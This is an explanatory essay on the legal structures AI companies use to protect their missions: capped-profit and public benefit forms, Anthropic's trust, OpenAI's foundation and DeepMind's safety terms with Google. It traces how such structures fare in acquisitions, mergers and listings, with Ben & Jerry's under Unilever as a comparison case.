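# Public-benefit and capped-profit structures at AI companies, and what happens to them in acquisitions

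## Who controls a company and who gets its profits

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most economically valuable work better than people. Several of the companies trying to build AGI have changed their legal form so that decisions about its use would not all depend on shareholders' profit. DeepMind, a London laboratory, asked for safety conditions when it sold itself to Google in 2014, and later tried to become a more independent company under its own charter. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015, took investors' money from 2019 on terms that capped their returns, and in October 2025 turned its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit controls. Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, lets a trust with no financial stake elect most of its directors.

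These arrangements all modify the ordinary business corporation, so that needs explaining first. Delaware's version matters most because OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic are both legally based there, as are about 68% of the Fortune 500, according to Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*.

### Shares, directors and duties

Petrel is an invented start-up that two founders, Ruth and Imran, set up in Delaware to build a general-purpose AI model. They file a charter, the document that creates the company and sets its basic rules, and issue themselves six million shares. A venture fund then pays $40 million for four million new shares. Each share usually gives its holder one vote and an equal part of any dividend, and of the price if someone buys the company. If Petrel is later sold for $1 billion, the fund receives $400 million because it holds 40%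 of the shares.

Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, Petrel's board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do. Stockholders (the American word for shareholders), such as the founders and the fund, elect the directors, and whoever holds a majority of the votes can normally remove them, with or without a reason. The board hires and fires the chief executive. A few major transactions need the stockholders' consent as well as the board's, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. Ruth and Imran have 60% of the votes, so they pick the whole board. They will lose that power if Petrel sells so many new shares that their share of the votes drops below half.

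Directors owe the company legal duties of loyalty and care, known as fiduciary duties. In an ordinary US corporation, they exercise these duties for the benefit of its stockholders. Loyalty forbids directors from using their position for personal gain, and care requires them to make informed decisions. Under the "business judgment rule", a Delaware court will not second-guess a decision that directors with no conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. Petrel's directors could therefore hold back a model for six months of safety testing and defend the delay in court by arguing that an accident would ruin the business, but it would be legally risky to say they did it to protect the public at the stockholders' expense.

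Directors have less freedom when their company is for sale. The law professor Dammann told Engadget that under the Revlon doctrine, from a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court case, directors of a listed company must sell to the highest bidder under certain conditions. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong man to own a public forum, because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation.

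### Control without profit, profit without control

Control rights are the power to choose directors and approve major decisions. Cash-flow rights are the claim on a company's profits and on the proceeds if it is sold. At Petrel's founding, the founders hold 60% of both and the fund holds 40%, but the law doesn't require the two to match. Suppose the charter gives ten votes to each share held by a founder and one vote to every other share, and Ruth and Imran later own only three million of the ten million shares between them. They then hold 30% of the cash-flow rights but 30 million of the 37 million votes, or about 81%.

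Google and Facebook went public with such "dual-class" shares. *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) explains why founders and investors each want control. Investors often cannot tell whether poor results come from bad luck or a bad manager, so they want the power to dismiss the manager or close the business. Founders fear that investors will use that power too early. In the paper's example, investors controlled Henry Ford's first car company and shut it down while he was still perfecting the design. Investors also controlled his second company, and replaced him with Henry Leland, who renamed it Cadillac and sold the car Ford had designed. Ford insisted on keeping control of his third, the Ford Motor Company.

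That account doesn't quite apply to a company with a public mission. Ford's investors stood to share in whatever his stubbornness earned. An AI company's founders may want control, or want to give it to somebody trustworthy, so that the company can turn down profit, and it is much harder to persuade a venture fund to invest on those terms. Fried and Reiter's main criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), is that both companies raise billions from investors who want profit and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much of it to give up. Control can be completely separate from any claim on profits. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the stock with which Anthropic's trust elects most of the board carries no economic rights.

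The founders of these companies accepted the difficulty because they thought the worst consequences of a bad decision would fall on people who own no shares. If someone plans an attack with Petrel's model, a stockholder can lose what he paid for his stock, but the victims have no vote in the company. *Public Good or Private Gain?*, by Lévesque (2026), finds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic share the premise that AI affects society too broadly to leave to corporate incentives alone. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, traces the founders' distrust of the profit motive to risks ranging from terrorism and disinformation to a superintelligent system whose goals conflict with human values. Competition adds to these risks, because a rival that releases first may take the customers and the next round of funding, which gives a board that answers to investors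 a reason to cut testing short. Yet the work costs far more than donors gave. OpenAI created its for-profit arm to sell equity, and Anthropic raised $7 billion in a single year, mostly from Amazon and Google, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Anthropic's founders also sought commercial success on principle. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by their outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, reports the argument that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. But this argument justifies joining the race whose pressure the company's structure is supposed to resist.

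### Four things a founder can change

Ruth and Imran can start with the purpose stated in Petrel's charter. Most charters allow any lawful business, but theirs could commit the company to developing AI safely for everyone's benefit. That would widen what directors may or must consider. A stated purpose is weak protection on its own, because people with enough votes can usually amend the charter. Gadinis (2026) notes that Musk's company xAI spent about a year as a Nevada public benefit corporation and then went back to the ordinary form, without an acquirer's involvement.

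A company can also limit how much it pays investors. Once they have received the maximum, extra profit gives them no reason to press for a hasty launch. Until then, they have the same incentive as investors in any other company. Under a cap of 100 times the investment, which OpenAI offered in 2019, Petrel's fund could collect $4 billion on its $40 million before the cap had any effect.

Changing who appoints the directors has more effect on daily decisions. Under section 141, a charter may give any class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, and only holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Petrel could issue a trust a single special share with the right to elect three of its five directors. The trust would still elect the majority of the board even if the fund bought every other share.

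The people a company's mission is meant to protect usually cannot sue to enforce it. Stockholders can, but they have little reason to sue over a reckless decision that was profitable. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* raises this problem with Anthropic's trust, which the company and groups of long-standing stockholders may enforce, arguing that they might well sue trustees who damage the business but are unlikely to sue trustees who allow unsafe products. A nonprofit's mission is easier to enforce, at least in principle, because a state attorney general, who has no financial stake in the nonprofit, can sue its directors for neglecting its purpose.

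The legal forms that AI companies have used or proposed combine these protections differently.

- An **ordinary corporation** is a for-profit company whose stockholders elect the board.
- A **nonprofit** may earn a surplus but cannot distribute it to owners.
- A **company limited by guarantee** is a UK company without shares, whose members promise a small fixed sum towards its debts if it closes. Most are nonprofits. DeepMind planned its "global interest company" in this form. Delaware's nearest equivalent is the nonstock corporation, which has members in place of stockholders.
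- A **capped-profit company** is a for-profit whose investors' returns stop at a fixed multiple of their investment, with the rest going to a nonprofit.
- A **public benefit corporation (PBC)** is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter.
- A **PBC with a controlling foundation or trust** adds an outside body that chooses all or most of the directors. A foundation, in this setting, is a nonprofit corporation; a trust is an arrangement in which trustees hold property, such as special shares, for a set purpose.

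| Form | Stated purpose | Limit on payouts | Who appoints directors | Who can enforce the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Any lawful business, for stockholders | None | Stockholders | Nobody; stockholders can sue over their own interests |
| Nonprofit | Charitable purpose | Total | Usually the sitting directors | Directors; state attorney general |
| Company limited by guarantee | Whatever its articles state | Total, if the articles forbid payouts | Usually the members | Members; also the charity regulator, if it is a charity |
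| Capped profit (OpenAI, 2019) | Nonprofit's mission ranks above profit | Fixed multiple | Nonprofit's board | The nonprofit; attorney general, over the nonprofit |
| PBC | Balance of three interests | None | Stockholders | Stockholders |
| PBC with foundation (OpenAI, 2025) | Balance of three interests | None for investors | Foundation, all of them | Stockholders, including the foundation; attorney general, over the foundation |
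| PBC with trust (Anthropic) | Balance of three interests | None | Trust, a majority | Stockholders; for the trust's terms, the company and long-standing stockholders |

The payout column is where founders have given most ground. OpenAI went from a total limit to a cap to no limit on investors in ten years, and Anthropic never had one. Both companies now rely mainly on the power to appoint directors, which makes it important to know how an acquirer could get around that power. (An acquirer is a company that buys another, or gains equivalent control of its staff, technology or decisions.)

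### How control passes

A merger is the most thorough way to remove the protections. The boards of Petrel and the buyer agree on terms, Petrel's stockholders vote, and their shares turn into cash or shares of the buyer. The agreement can also replace Petrel's charter, so one vote can remove all four protections. The main defence is a separate veto. According to Fried and Reiter, the OpenAI Foundation has one over major transactions.

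In a share purchase, the buyer can bypass the board by offering to buy stock directly from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* sets out an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that explains why even shareholders with ethical concerns sell. Each owns too few shares to decide the outcome, so each feels little responsibility for it and takes the money. Shareholders who would all prefer a careful company can therefore end up selling it to a careless owner. A buyer with a majority of votes can replace the directors and can then usually rewrite the purpose and any payout limit in the charter. The buyer also becomes the main party entitled to sue over either.

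Some designs block this route or slow it down. A company limited by guarantee has no shares to buy, and directors whom a trust elects through its own class of stock keep their seats. On a staggered board, a third of the directors come up for election each year, and stockholders can normally remove them early only for cause, so a hostile buyer has to win two annual elections to get a majority. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic will adopt a staggered board once most of its co-founders have left and their special voting stock is gone.

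In an asset purchase, the buyer pays Petrel for its model, code and data but doesn't acquire the company. Petrel keeps its charter, its directors and the cash from the sale. Its protections no longer cover the technology unless the sale contract says so. If the seller is a nonprofit, it must still use the money for its purpose, but the buyer isn't bound by that purpose. Delaware requires a stockholder vote on a sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets. AI companies often keep their technology in subsidiaries, which makes it less clear whose stockholders get that vote. *Megasubsidiaries and Asset Sales under Section 271* discusses this problem.

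A large investor can get much of the same influence with a minority stake by attaching conditions to the money, such as board seats or a veto over budgets and sales. Vice Chancellor Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, opens one opinion by calling it "another case" in which investors had a company grant them extensive governance rights before they took it public. The payout limit is the term most likely to be removed, since it directly limits the investor's return. When OpenAI set out in December 2024 to replace its capped structure, it said that investors at that scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Giving investors board seats can also dilute the founders' power to appoint directors. The company's stated purpose tends to survive, perhaps because it costs investors little.

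In a hire-and-license deal, a large company recruits a start-up's leading staff and licenses its technology without buying its shares. The four protections remain legally in force, but the people they were meant to bind have left the company. OpenAI came close to a version of this in November 2023, when its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board gave way and took Altman back, even though its legal powers had not changed and the employees, who held equity, had no formal say over it.

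A stock-market listing does not by itself remove these protections either, but it gives directors a daily share price to worry about, and if the shares carry ordinary votes, anyone with enough money can start buying up votes. How much protection remains therefore depends on the terms of the listing. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it joined the Nasdaq in November 2026. It sold the public very little control. *Anthropic IPO* (Financial Express) describes a prospectus under which holders of the public shares together have 49.9% of the votes on general matters, a single share belonging to the co-founders' own company has 50.1%, and the trust elects most of the board. OpenAI filed confidential papers for a listing in June 2026 without settling on a date (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential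 SEC paperwork for IPO*). If it lists with its present structure, the foundation, rather than a block of founders' votes, will keep new stockholders from choosing the directors.

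## Safety conditions in a sale contract: DeepMind's terms with Google

The simplest way to protect a company's mission in a sale is to have the buyer make a promise, which lawyers call a covenant, in the purchase agreement or in a separate contract signed alongside it. The buyer gets all the control and cash-flow rights but owes someone a duty to use them in a certain way. This is the weakest of the designs that AI companies have tried, mostly because of whom the buyer owes that duty.

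Suppose a search company buys Petrel, the invented start-up, for $1 billion and promises never to supply its model to an army, then does so three years later. Normally only the parties to a contract can sue over it. Petrel may be a party, but the search company now owns it and picks its directors, who are not going to sue their owner. The venture fund has already received its $400 million and loses nothing by the breach, so a court would have little to award it. Ruth and Imran may have a claim if they signed in their own names, but they now work for the company they would be suing, and probably hold stock in it that they would forfeit by leaving. The people who might be hurt by an army's use of the model never signed the contract, and purchase agreements usually state that outsiders get no rights under them. The parties can also agree to cancel the promise without telling anyone.

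A careful seller can fix some of this. The contract can give a body outside the buyer's control the right to sue, and entitle it to an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) instead of money. The parties can publish the terms so that outsiders will notice a breach. No public evidence suggests that DeepMind's founders got any of these protections.

### The sale and its three reported conditions

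Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Peter Thiel, an early backer, declined to invest further in late 2012, and Hassabis disliked the time that fundraising took from research. Elon Musk, who had also invested, may have helped interest Google in the company by boasting of his stake to Google's co-founder Larry Page.

Facebook also tried to buy DeepMind. According to press reports at the time, Facebook ended the talks in 2013. But Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for his history of DeepMind, writes that Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down, even though Facebook offered more money than Google, because Zuckerberg didn't seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk made an unsuccessful bid early in 2014. Google announced the purchase on January 26, 2014, without publishing the price. Newspapers reported figures from $400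 million to $650 million.

Because other companies also wanted to buy DeepMind, its founders could ask for something besides money. But Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could supply enough computing power. DeepMind's daily need for that computing power weakened his position after the sale, since a threat to leave over a broken promise would not have been very convincing.

Accounts of the deal mention three conditions, and the bar on military use has the strongest evidence. Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in January 2015 that the acquisition terms ruled out military or intelligence uses of technology from DeepMind. He also confirmed that Google had agreed to an ethics board as part of the deal, which he called an independent advisory committee and said was still being formed. Hassabis negotiated the sale and was speaking on the record, so there is little reason to doubt that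 both conditions existed. Neither company has published the contract, though, so its wording, duration and exceptions remain unknown.

Another reported condition is much stronger, but the evidence for it is much weaker. In 2019 *1843*, The Economist's magazine, described a contract called the "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", which Google and DeepMind had signed in the year before the acquisition. According to 9to5Google's summary, the contract prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create. The source was one unnamed person familiar with the transaction. Futurism also covered the story but relied on the magazine's anonymous sources, so the later articles don't independently confirm the agreement.

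This is hard to reconcile with what Hassabis told Levy, because a board with sole control of AGI could overrule Google and an advisory committee could not. Perhaps there were two bodies, or one whose powers would grow once AGI arrived. Even if the magazine had every detail right, the agreement would have had little effect on ordinary business, because it gave the board control only over AGI. Someone would also have had to decide whether AGI had arrived, and Google would have had a large financial interest in the answer being no. Some of the magazine's sources doubted that DeepMind would ever build AGI.

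### The safety board meets once

Suleyman pressed harder than the other founders for Google to accept a safety board. The board's only known meeting took place in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where DeepMind's leaders set out their plans. Google has never published a list of members, but Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, attended the meeting.

No account of the meeting records a decision. The board had little to decide, since DeepMind was far from anything it would have called AGI, and no known rule gave members a vote on what Google did in the meantime. Musk and Page also disagreed on the most basic question, whether to worry about AI replacing humanity. Page thought such worry was "speciesist", meaning prejudiced in favor of one's own species.

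Four months later, Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, with Hoffman among its donors. By Mallaby's account, Hassabis felt that he had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith and that they had used what they heard to double-cross him. Musk had wanted DeepMind for himself the year before and was still bitter about losing it. DeepMind could hardly keep sharing confidential plans with a competitor's founder, and there is no report of a second meeting.

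Musk's conflict of interest was unusually blatant, but I expect milder conflicts on any such board, because people who know and care enough about AGI to oversee it often want to build it.

 

A contract can guard against this by barring members from starting or funding a rival. If DeepMind's terms had such a clause, nobody is known to have enforced it.

### What became of the military condition

The bar on military use lasted longer, but lost its force as DeepMind's work merged with Google's. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI helped analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The list covered the whole company but was narrower than the condition Hassabis had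 described, since Google said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas. It was also only a policy, which Google could change at any time.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group. The merged unit, Google DeepMind, develops Gemini, the model behind most of Google's AI products. Google could easily keep DeepMind's technology away from armies while DeepMind was a separate research lab. After the merger, keeping the promise in full would have meant withholding Google's main AI product from every military and intelligence customer. About 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 urging the company to end its military contracts.

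On February 4, 2025, Google dropped the list of prohibited applications from its principles. Hassabis announced the change in a post he wrote with James Manyika, another senior Google executive. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. That December, the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Gemini as its first model.

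The 2014 condition, as Hassabis described it, no longer restrains Google. The founders may have waived it, it may have covered only the technology DeepMind had at the time, or Google may be in breach. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the contract. The answer makes little practical difference, because the people most likely to have a right to sue show no sign of wanting to. Hassabis and Legg are Google executives, and Suleyman has run AI work at Microsoft since 2024.

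### Ben & Jerry's: a sale contract with its own board

The sellers of Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice-cream company known for its progressive politics, had obtained much more from their buyer fourteen years earlier. Unilever, a consumer-goods multinational, bought the company in 2000 for $326 million (Magic Baltimore, *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*). The directors had told prospective buyers that they would have to accept an independent board to look after the company's social mission (van den Hoek, 2025, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*). The directors were not in a strong bargaining position, because the share price had halved between 1993 and 1999 and Unilever's offer of $43.60 a share was well above the $38 offered by a group led by co-founder Ben Cohen.

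Fried and Reiter set out the powers of Ben & Jerry's board from the governing documents. Nine of the eleven seats belonged to independent directors, who elected their own successors and could be removed only at the request of a majority of them. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and brand integrity. It could stop the chief executive from licensing or otherwise using the trademark if a majority reasonably judged this inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity. It also directed the company's charitable giving. In the merger agreement, the parties accepted that a breach would cause irreparable damage and that Ben & Jerry's would be entitled to an injunction. Unilever kept finance, operations and everything else the documents did not give to the board, and it appointed the chief executive after consulting some of the directors.

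Unilever and the board kept their disputes private for about twenty years. According to the board's court filings, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. The board objected that the closure would devastate the local economy and betray the mission, and Unilever kept the plant open. If this account is accurate, the directors changed a business decision that the agreement left to Unilever.

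The contract separated mission from business but, as van den Hoek points out, set no procedure for deciding which was which. In July 2021, at the board's instigation and over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that its ice cream would no longer be sold in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and that it would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who made and sold it in Israel. The chief executive added a promise that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not approved this promise and publicly disowned it.

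Whether the directors had the power to do this depends on what the mission was. Fried and Reiter argue that it had always concerned matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones in milk, that it was "nonpartisan" under the charter, and that Ben & Jerry's had agreed in 2000 to help Unilever obtain the right to do business in Israel. But the mission statement that van den Hoek quotes also includes eliminating injustice in "international communities" and seeking nonviolent ways to achieve peace. Both readings are reasonable. A contract that committed an AI company to "safety" would be open to the same kind of dispute, with more at stake.

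In June 2022, without waiting for a court to rule on the question, Unilever ended Zinger's lawsuit by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The Ben & Jerry's board sued within days. That August, a federal judge declined to block the transfer, finding that Ben & Jerry's had not shown irreparable harm, despite the clause in the merger agreement. The board also alleged that Unilever had stopped paying the independent directors. If true, this shows how much pressure an owner can apply without changing anyone's formal powers.

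The two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever promised $5 million to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose. Her choices needed Unilever's consent, which it could not unreasonably withhold. Unilever then refused her first choices, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked further donations and suppressed four attempts to speak about Israel on social media. Unilever denied the claims.

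Fried and Reiter argue that the directors caused "double trouble" by hurting Unilever's investors and making permanent the sales they had wanted to end. The second claim is hard to dispute. The directors probably did hurt investors, since several US states sold Unilever securities in response to the boycott, but how much is uncertain. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall in Unilever's market value at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Unilever had also published disappointing results at around the time of the announcement, so the ice-cream dispute can't explain the whole fall. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

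Van den Hoek views the design more favorably, finding that the independent directors' seats protected the mission far better than the agreement's softer promises, which included an aim for measures of social performance to grow faster than sales. Her article appeared in 2025, before the dispute over the seats. Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands that December as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping 19.9% of the shares. New term limits followed within days, and by January 1, 2026, Magnum had removed all the independent directors, according to Magic Baltimore, which cites the trade publication Dairy Reporter. Magnum says it removed nobody and that the directors had become "ineligible", some because they had served too long and others because of alleged misconduct. The directors call this a breach of the merger agreement. According to van den Hoek, the agreement required the parent company,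 as sole shareholder, to elect whomever the independent directors designated. The directors' seats therefore depended on the owner honoring the agreement or a court enforcing it.

The courts have given them little help so far. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the charity that the company funds, won permission to join the lawsuit after Magnum stopped paying it (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). Magnum replied that it remained committed to funding the foundation and that its governance changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement". On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed major portions of the case against Unilever (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Cohen wants Magnum to sell the company to investors who share its values. He says the fight is over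 "whether it will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

Ben & Jerry's directors could make Unilever bargain with them for two decades, which DeepMind's safety board never managed with Google. The directors filled their own seats, held a veto over a defined set of decisions and could sue in the company's name. Their powers also appeared in a public proxy statement, the document that asked stockholders to approve the sale, so everyone could see when the two sides disagreed about them. Google could let DeepMind's safety board lapse after one meeting and hardly anyone outside would notice.

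A contract like Ben & Jerry's would not have protected DeepMind enough. A board can protect an ice-cream brand by refusing to license it, but to control an AI system it would need a say over the staff, the computers and the model itself. Unilever kept control of operations like these when it bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. After selling to Google, DeepMind's founders soon began asking for a separate company that would have more control over its own operations.

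## The global interest company: DeepMind's attempt to regain independence

DeepMind's founders hoped to create a "global interest company", a company limited by guarantee with no shares, no dividends and a legal obligation to follow its charter. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), they reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as theirs might become. Google owned all of DeepMind, so it would have had to give up its control and its claim on any profits. The two sides discussed this and weaker forms of independence from 2015 to 2021, but Google kept its control and its claim on profits.

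### A company with no shares

The members of a company limited by guarantee often promise as little as £1 towards its debts. They vote on much the same questions as shareholders, including who sits on the board, but have no shares to sell. Charities, clubs and professional bodies often take this form, but large businesses can use it too. Bupa, an international health insurer, has no shareholders and reinvests its profits.

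The form alone doesn't rule out payouts. Under the Companies Act 2006, the articles of association (the British counterpart of a Delaware charter) may give members, but no one else, a right to share the profits. DeepMind's founders would have needed an explicit ban in the articles to guarantee that nobody received a dividend.

Having to follow a charter would have changed the directors' legal duty. Directors of an ordinary UK company must promote its success for the benefit of its shareholders, while taking account of employees, customers and the community. If a company exists for some other purpose, its directors must pursue that purpose instead. If DeepMind's purpose had been to develop AGI safely for everyone, its directors could have turned down a profitable military contract without having to argue that the refusal would eventually benefit shareholders. They might have had a duty to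 turn it down, although courts rarely overrule a director's honest judgment about what a company's purpose requires.

The charter would have had the most force as part of the company's articles, because directors must obey the articles and members can sue on the company's behalf if directors breach them. As a separate statement of principles, it would have been about as easy to change as the list of prohibited applications that Google dropped in 2025.

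Suppose Ruth and Imran had founded Petrel in London as a company limited by guarantee, with nine members who have one vote each. Petrel would have no shares to sell to the search company that wants to buy it, and no venture fund could press for a sale to get its money back. Members who resigned would receive nothing, so members would have no financial reason to welcome a careless new owner.

The search company could still get control by having its people admitted as members. Five of the nine members could replace the directors, and seven could rewrite the articles, which normally takes three-quarters of the votes. The founders could guard against this by making the most important articles harder to change, for instance by requiring every member to agree. An asset purchase would also still be possible if the directors agreed to sell the model and code.

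### Members, staff and money

The power to choose members therefore matters as much in this kind of company as the power to buy shares does in an ordinary one. The founders might choose them, the members might choose their own successors, or outside bodies such as universities might each nominate one. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks, is a company limited by guarantee that once had dozens of members. Since 2015 its only member has been the government's transport secretary, so control passed to one person without any sale of shares. If Google had been the only member of a global interest company, it could have picked every director.

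Paying staff would also have been harder. AI companies compete for researchers with stock as well as salaries, and a company without shares has no stock to give. In *DeepMind and Google*, the 2019 magazine article that revealed the ethics and safety review agreement, Hodson estimates that the stock Hassabis received in the acquisition was worth about £100 million. DeepMind could have paid higher salaries, or bonuses that rose with the company's estimated value. But those bonuses would have given researchers much the same reason as shareholders to want a product released early, even if the company's articles of association banned dividends.

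An independent DeepMind would also have needed a way to fund its research. A company limited by guarantee can take gifts, borrow, or sell services and licenses, but it can't offer investors a share of its future value. Loans are a poor way to fund work that may earn nothing for years, because lenders want repayment whether or not the research succeeds. DeepMind charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services in 2017, according to Hodson. It spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million. The obvious source of money was a long contract with Google, but DeepMind would then have relied on its former owner for most of its income and probably for its computers as well. That dependence would have given Google influence over DeepMind even without a vote.

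### The earlier plan for a three-way board

The global interest company was a bigger break with Google than the previous plan, under which DeepMind would have been a semi-independent company within Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015. DeepMind's board would have had three directors from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

A majority on the nine-member board would have required five votes. If everyone attended and each side voted together, neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could have won a vote without at least two of the independents. The independents would therefore have decided every serious dispute, and the most valuable power in the arrangement would have been choosing them. If Alphabet and DeepMind had to agree on each name, for example, either could have blocked anyone likely to vote against it.

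Alphabet would also still have owned the company. Shareholders in a UK company can normally remove any director by a simple majority, even if the company has promised that director a longer term. The company can weaken this power by giving some shares extra votes on a director's removal, or a shareholder can promise not to use it. Such a promise would have put DeepMind in roughly the same position as Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors lost their seats when a new parent company disputed what it had agreed to.

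Alphabet could also have put pressure on the company through its budget. Three independent board members sympathetic to DeepMind could have outvoted Alphabet on how to use an AI system, but they couldn't have made Alphabet fund the next one. Alphabet paused the expansion of Google Fiber, its internet provider, once it became clear that a return would take decades. Hodson reports that AI researchers privately wondered whether DeepMind would be "Porated", after Ruth Porat, Alphabet's cost-cutting chief financial officer.

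### The talks from 2015 to 2021

Google was the first to suggest making DeepMind semi-independent, in 2015, according to Mallaby, whose history of DeepMind gives the fullest account of the talks. Google was reorganizing under Alphabet that year, and the arrangement would have put DeepMind alongside its other ventures. By the summer of 2016 the talks had produced a term sheet, a short and usually non-binding document that sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers draft the contracts. The term sheet met objections in November.

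The founders also worked on a plan to raise $5 billion. In January 2017 Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder and by then a donor to OpenAI, committed $1 billion. Microsoft had just bought LinkedIn for $26 billion, which made him one of the few people who could offer that much. He joined Microsoft's board that March, so under the plan DeepMind would have left Google with the help of a backer who had ties to two of its competitors.

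The global interest company would have had no shares, so it is unclear how Hoffman would have put money into it. He could have donated the money, lent it, or invested in a separate business that held rights to some of DeepMind's products. A donation would have suited the structure best, but few people can give away a billion dollars, and the founders needed four billion more.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, proposed splitting DeepMind. If Google had kept the teams that improved its products and the founders had taken the long-term research, it would have been hard to decide which people and code belonged on which side, because DeepMind used related methods in both kinds of work, from playing Go to cooling Google's data centers. A research company without the product teams would also have had less to sell to Google in return for funding.

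In June 2017 the founders told their staff about the plan for a new structure. Google had not yet agreed to it, and later replied with a marked-up draft. The founders may have meant the announcement to put pressure on Google, which would now disappoint hundreds of researchers if it refused. The announcement also committed the founders, in front of their employees, to something they couldn't deliver without Google's agreement.

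Meanwhile, Google could still move parts of DeepMind into its own divisions. In November 2018 it announced that DeepMind Health, which made an app to warn hospital doctors when patients were deteriorating, would join the new Google Health division. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals only three days' notice, according to documents that Hodson cites. Suleyman, who had led the health work, had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said that no contract would move without the hospital's consent and that Google couldn't use the data for its other products. DeepMind had made its 2016 promise partly to reassure patients about Google, and even if both later assurances held, patients now had to trust Google to keep that promise.

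The people involved changed too. Suleyman moved from DeepMind to a job at Google at the end of 2019. Larry Page, whom Hodson describes as DeepMind's sympathizer at the top of Alphabet, stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive that December, and Pichai replaced him. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin still held a majority of Alphabet's votes, so they could have pushed a deal through if they had wanted it enough.

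The talks ended in April 2021, and Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort to negotiate more autonomy was over. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarizes the Journal's report that Alphabet had called off the talks. It also lists, among the options DeepMind had proposed, a partial spin-out, in which a parent company moves some of a business, or some of its shares, to new owners and keeps the rest.

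### Could the founders have walked out?

With Hoffman's money, the founders could also resign and start again. Threatening to do so would have worked only if Google believed that they might leave and that their departure would hurt it.

Google's legal position was strong. A UK employer normally owns the code and inventions that its staff produce in their jobs, so if the founders had left, Google would have kept AlphaGo (DeepMind's champion Go program), DeepMind's other software and all its unpublished results. The reported review agreement gave DeepMind's ethics board control only over AGI, which did not yet exist. A new company could have used published papers and its researchers' general skills and knowledge, but it would have had to recreate everything else while Google's lawyers looked for signs of copying.

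Employment contracts would have slowed the founders further. English courts enforce a non-compete clause only if it protects a legitimate business interest and lasts no longer than necessary, usually months for an employee. They are more willing to enforce longer restrictions on someone who has sold a business, as Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman had. Contracts also often bar departing managers from recruiting former colleagues for a time. The founders could probably have waited out these restrictions, but AI was moving so fast that a year's delay would have been a serious setback.

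The founders also had money at stake. By 2019 they were close to the end of their "earn-out", the period they had to stay to receive their full payout from the acquisition. A source close to DeepMind told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed the end date back by two years. Hodson doubts that money would have kept Hassabis, who cared about it mainly as a means to AGI. It may have mattered more to the people he would have needed to take with him.

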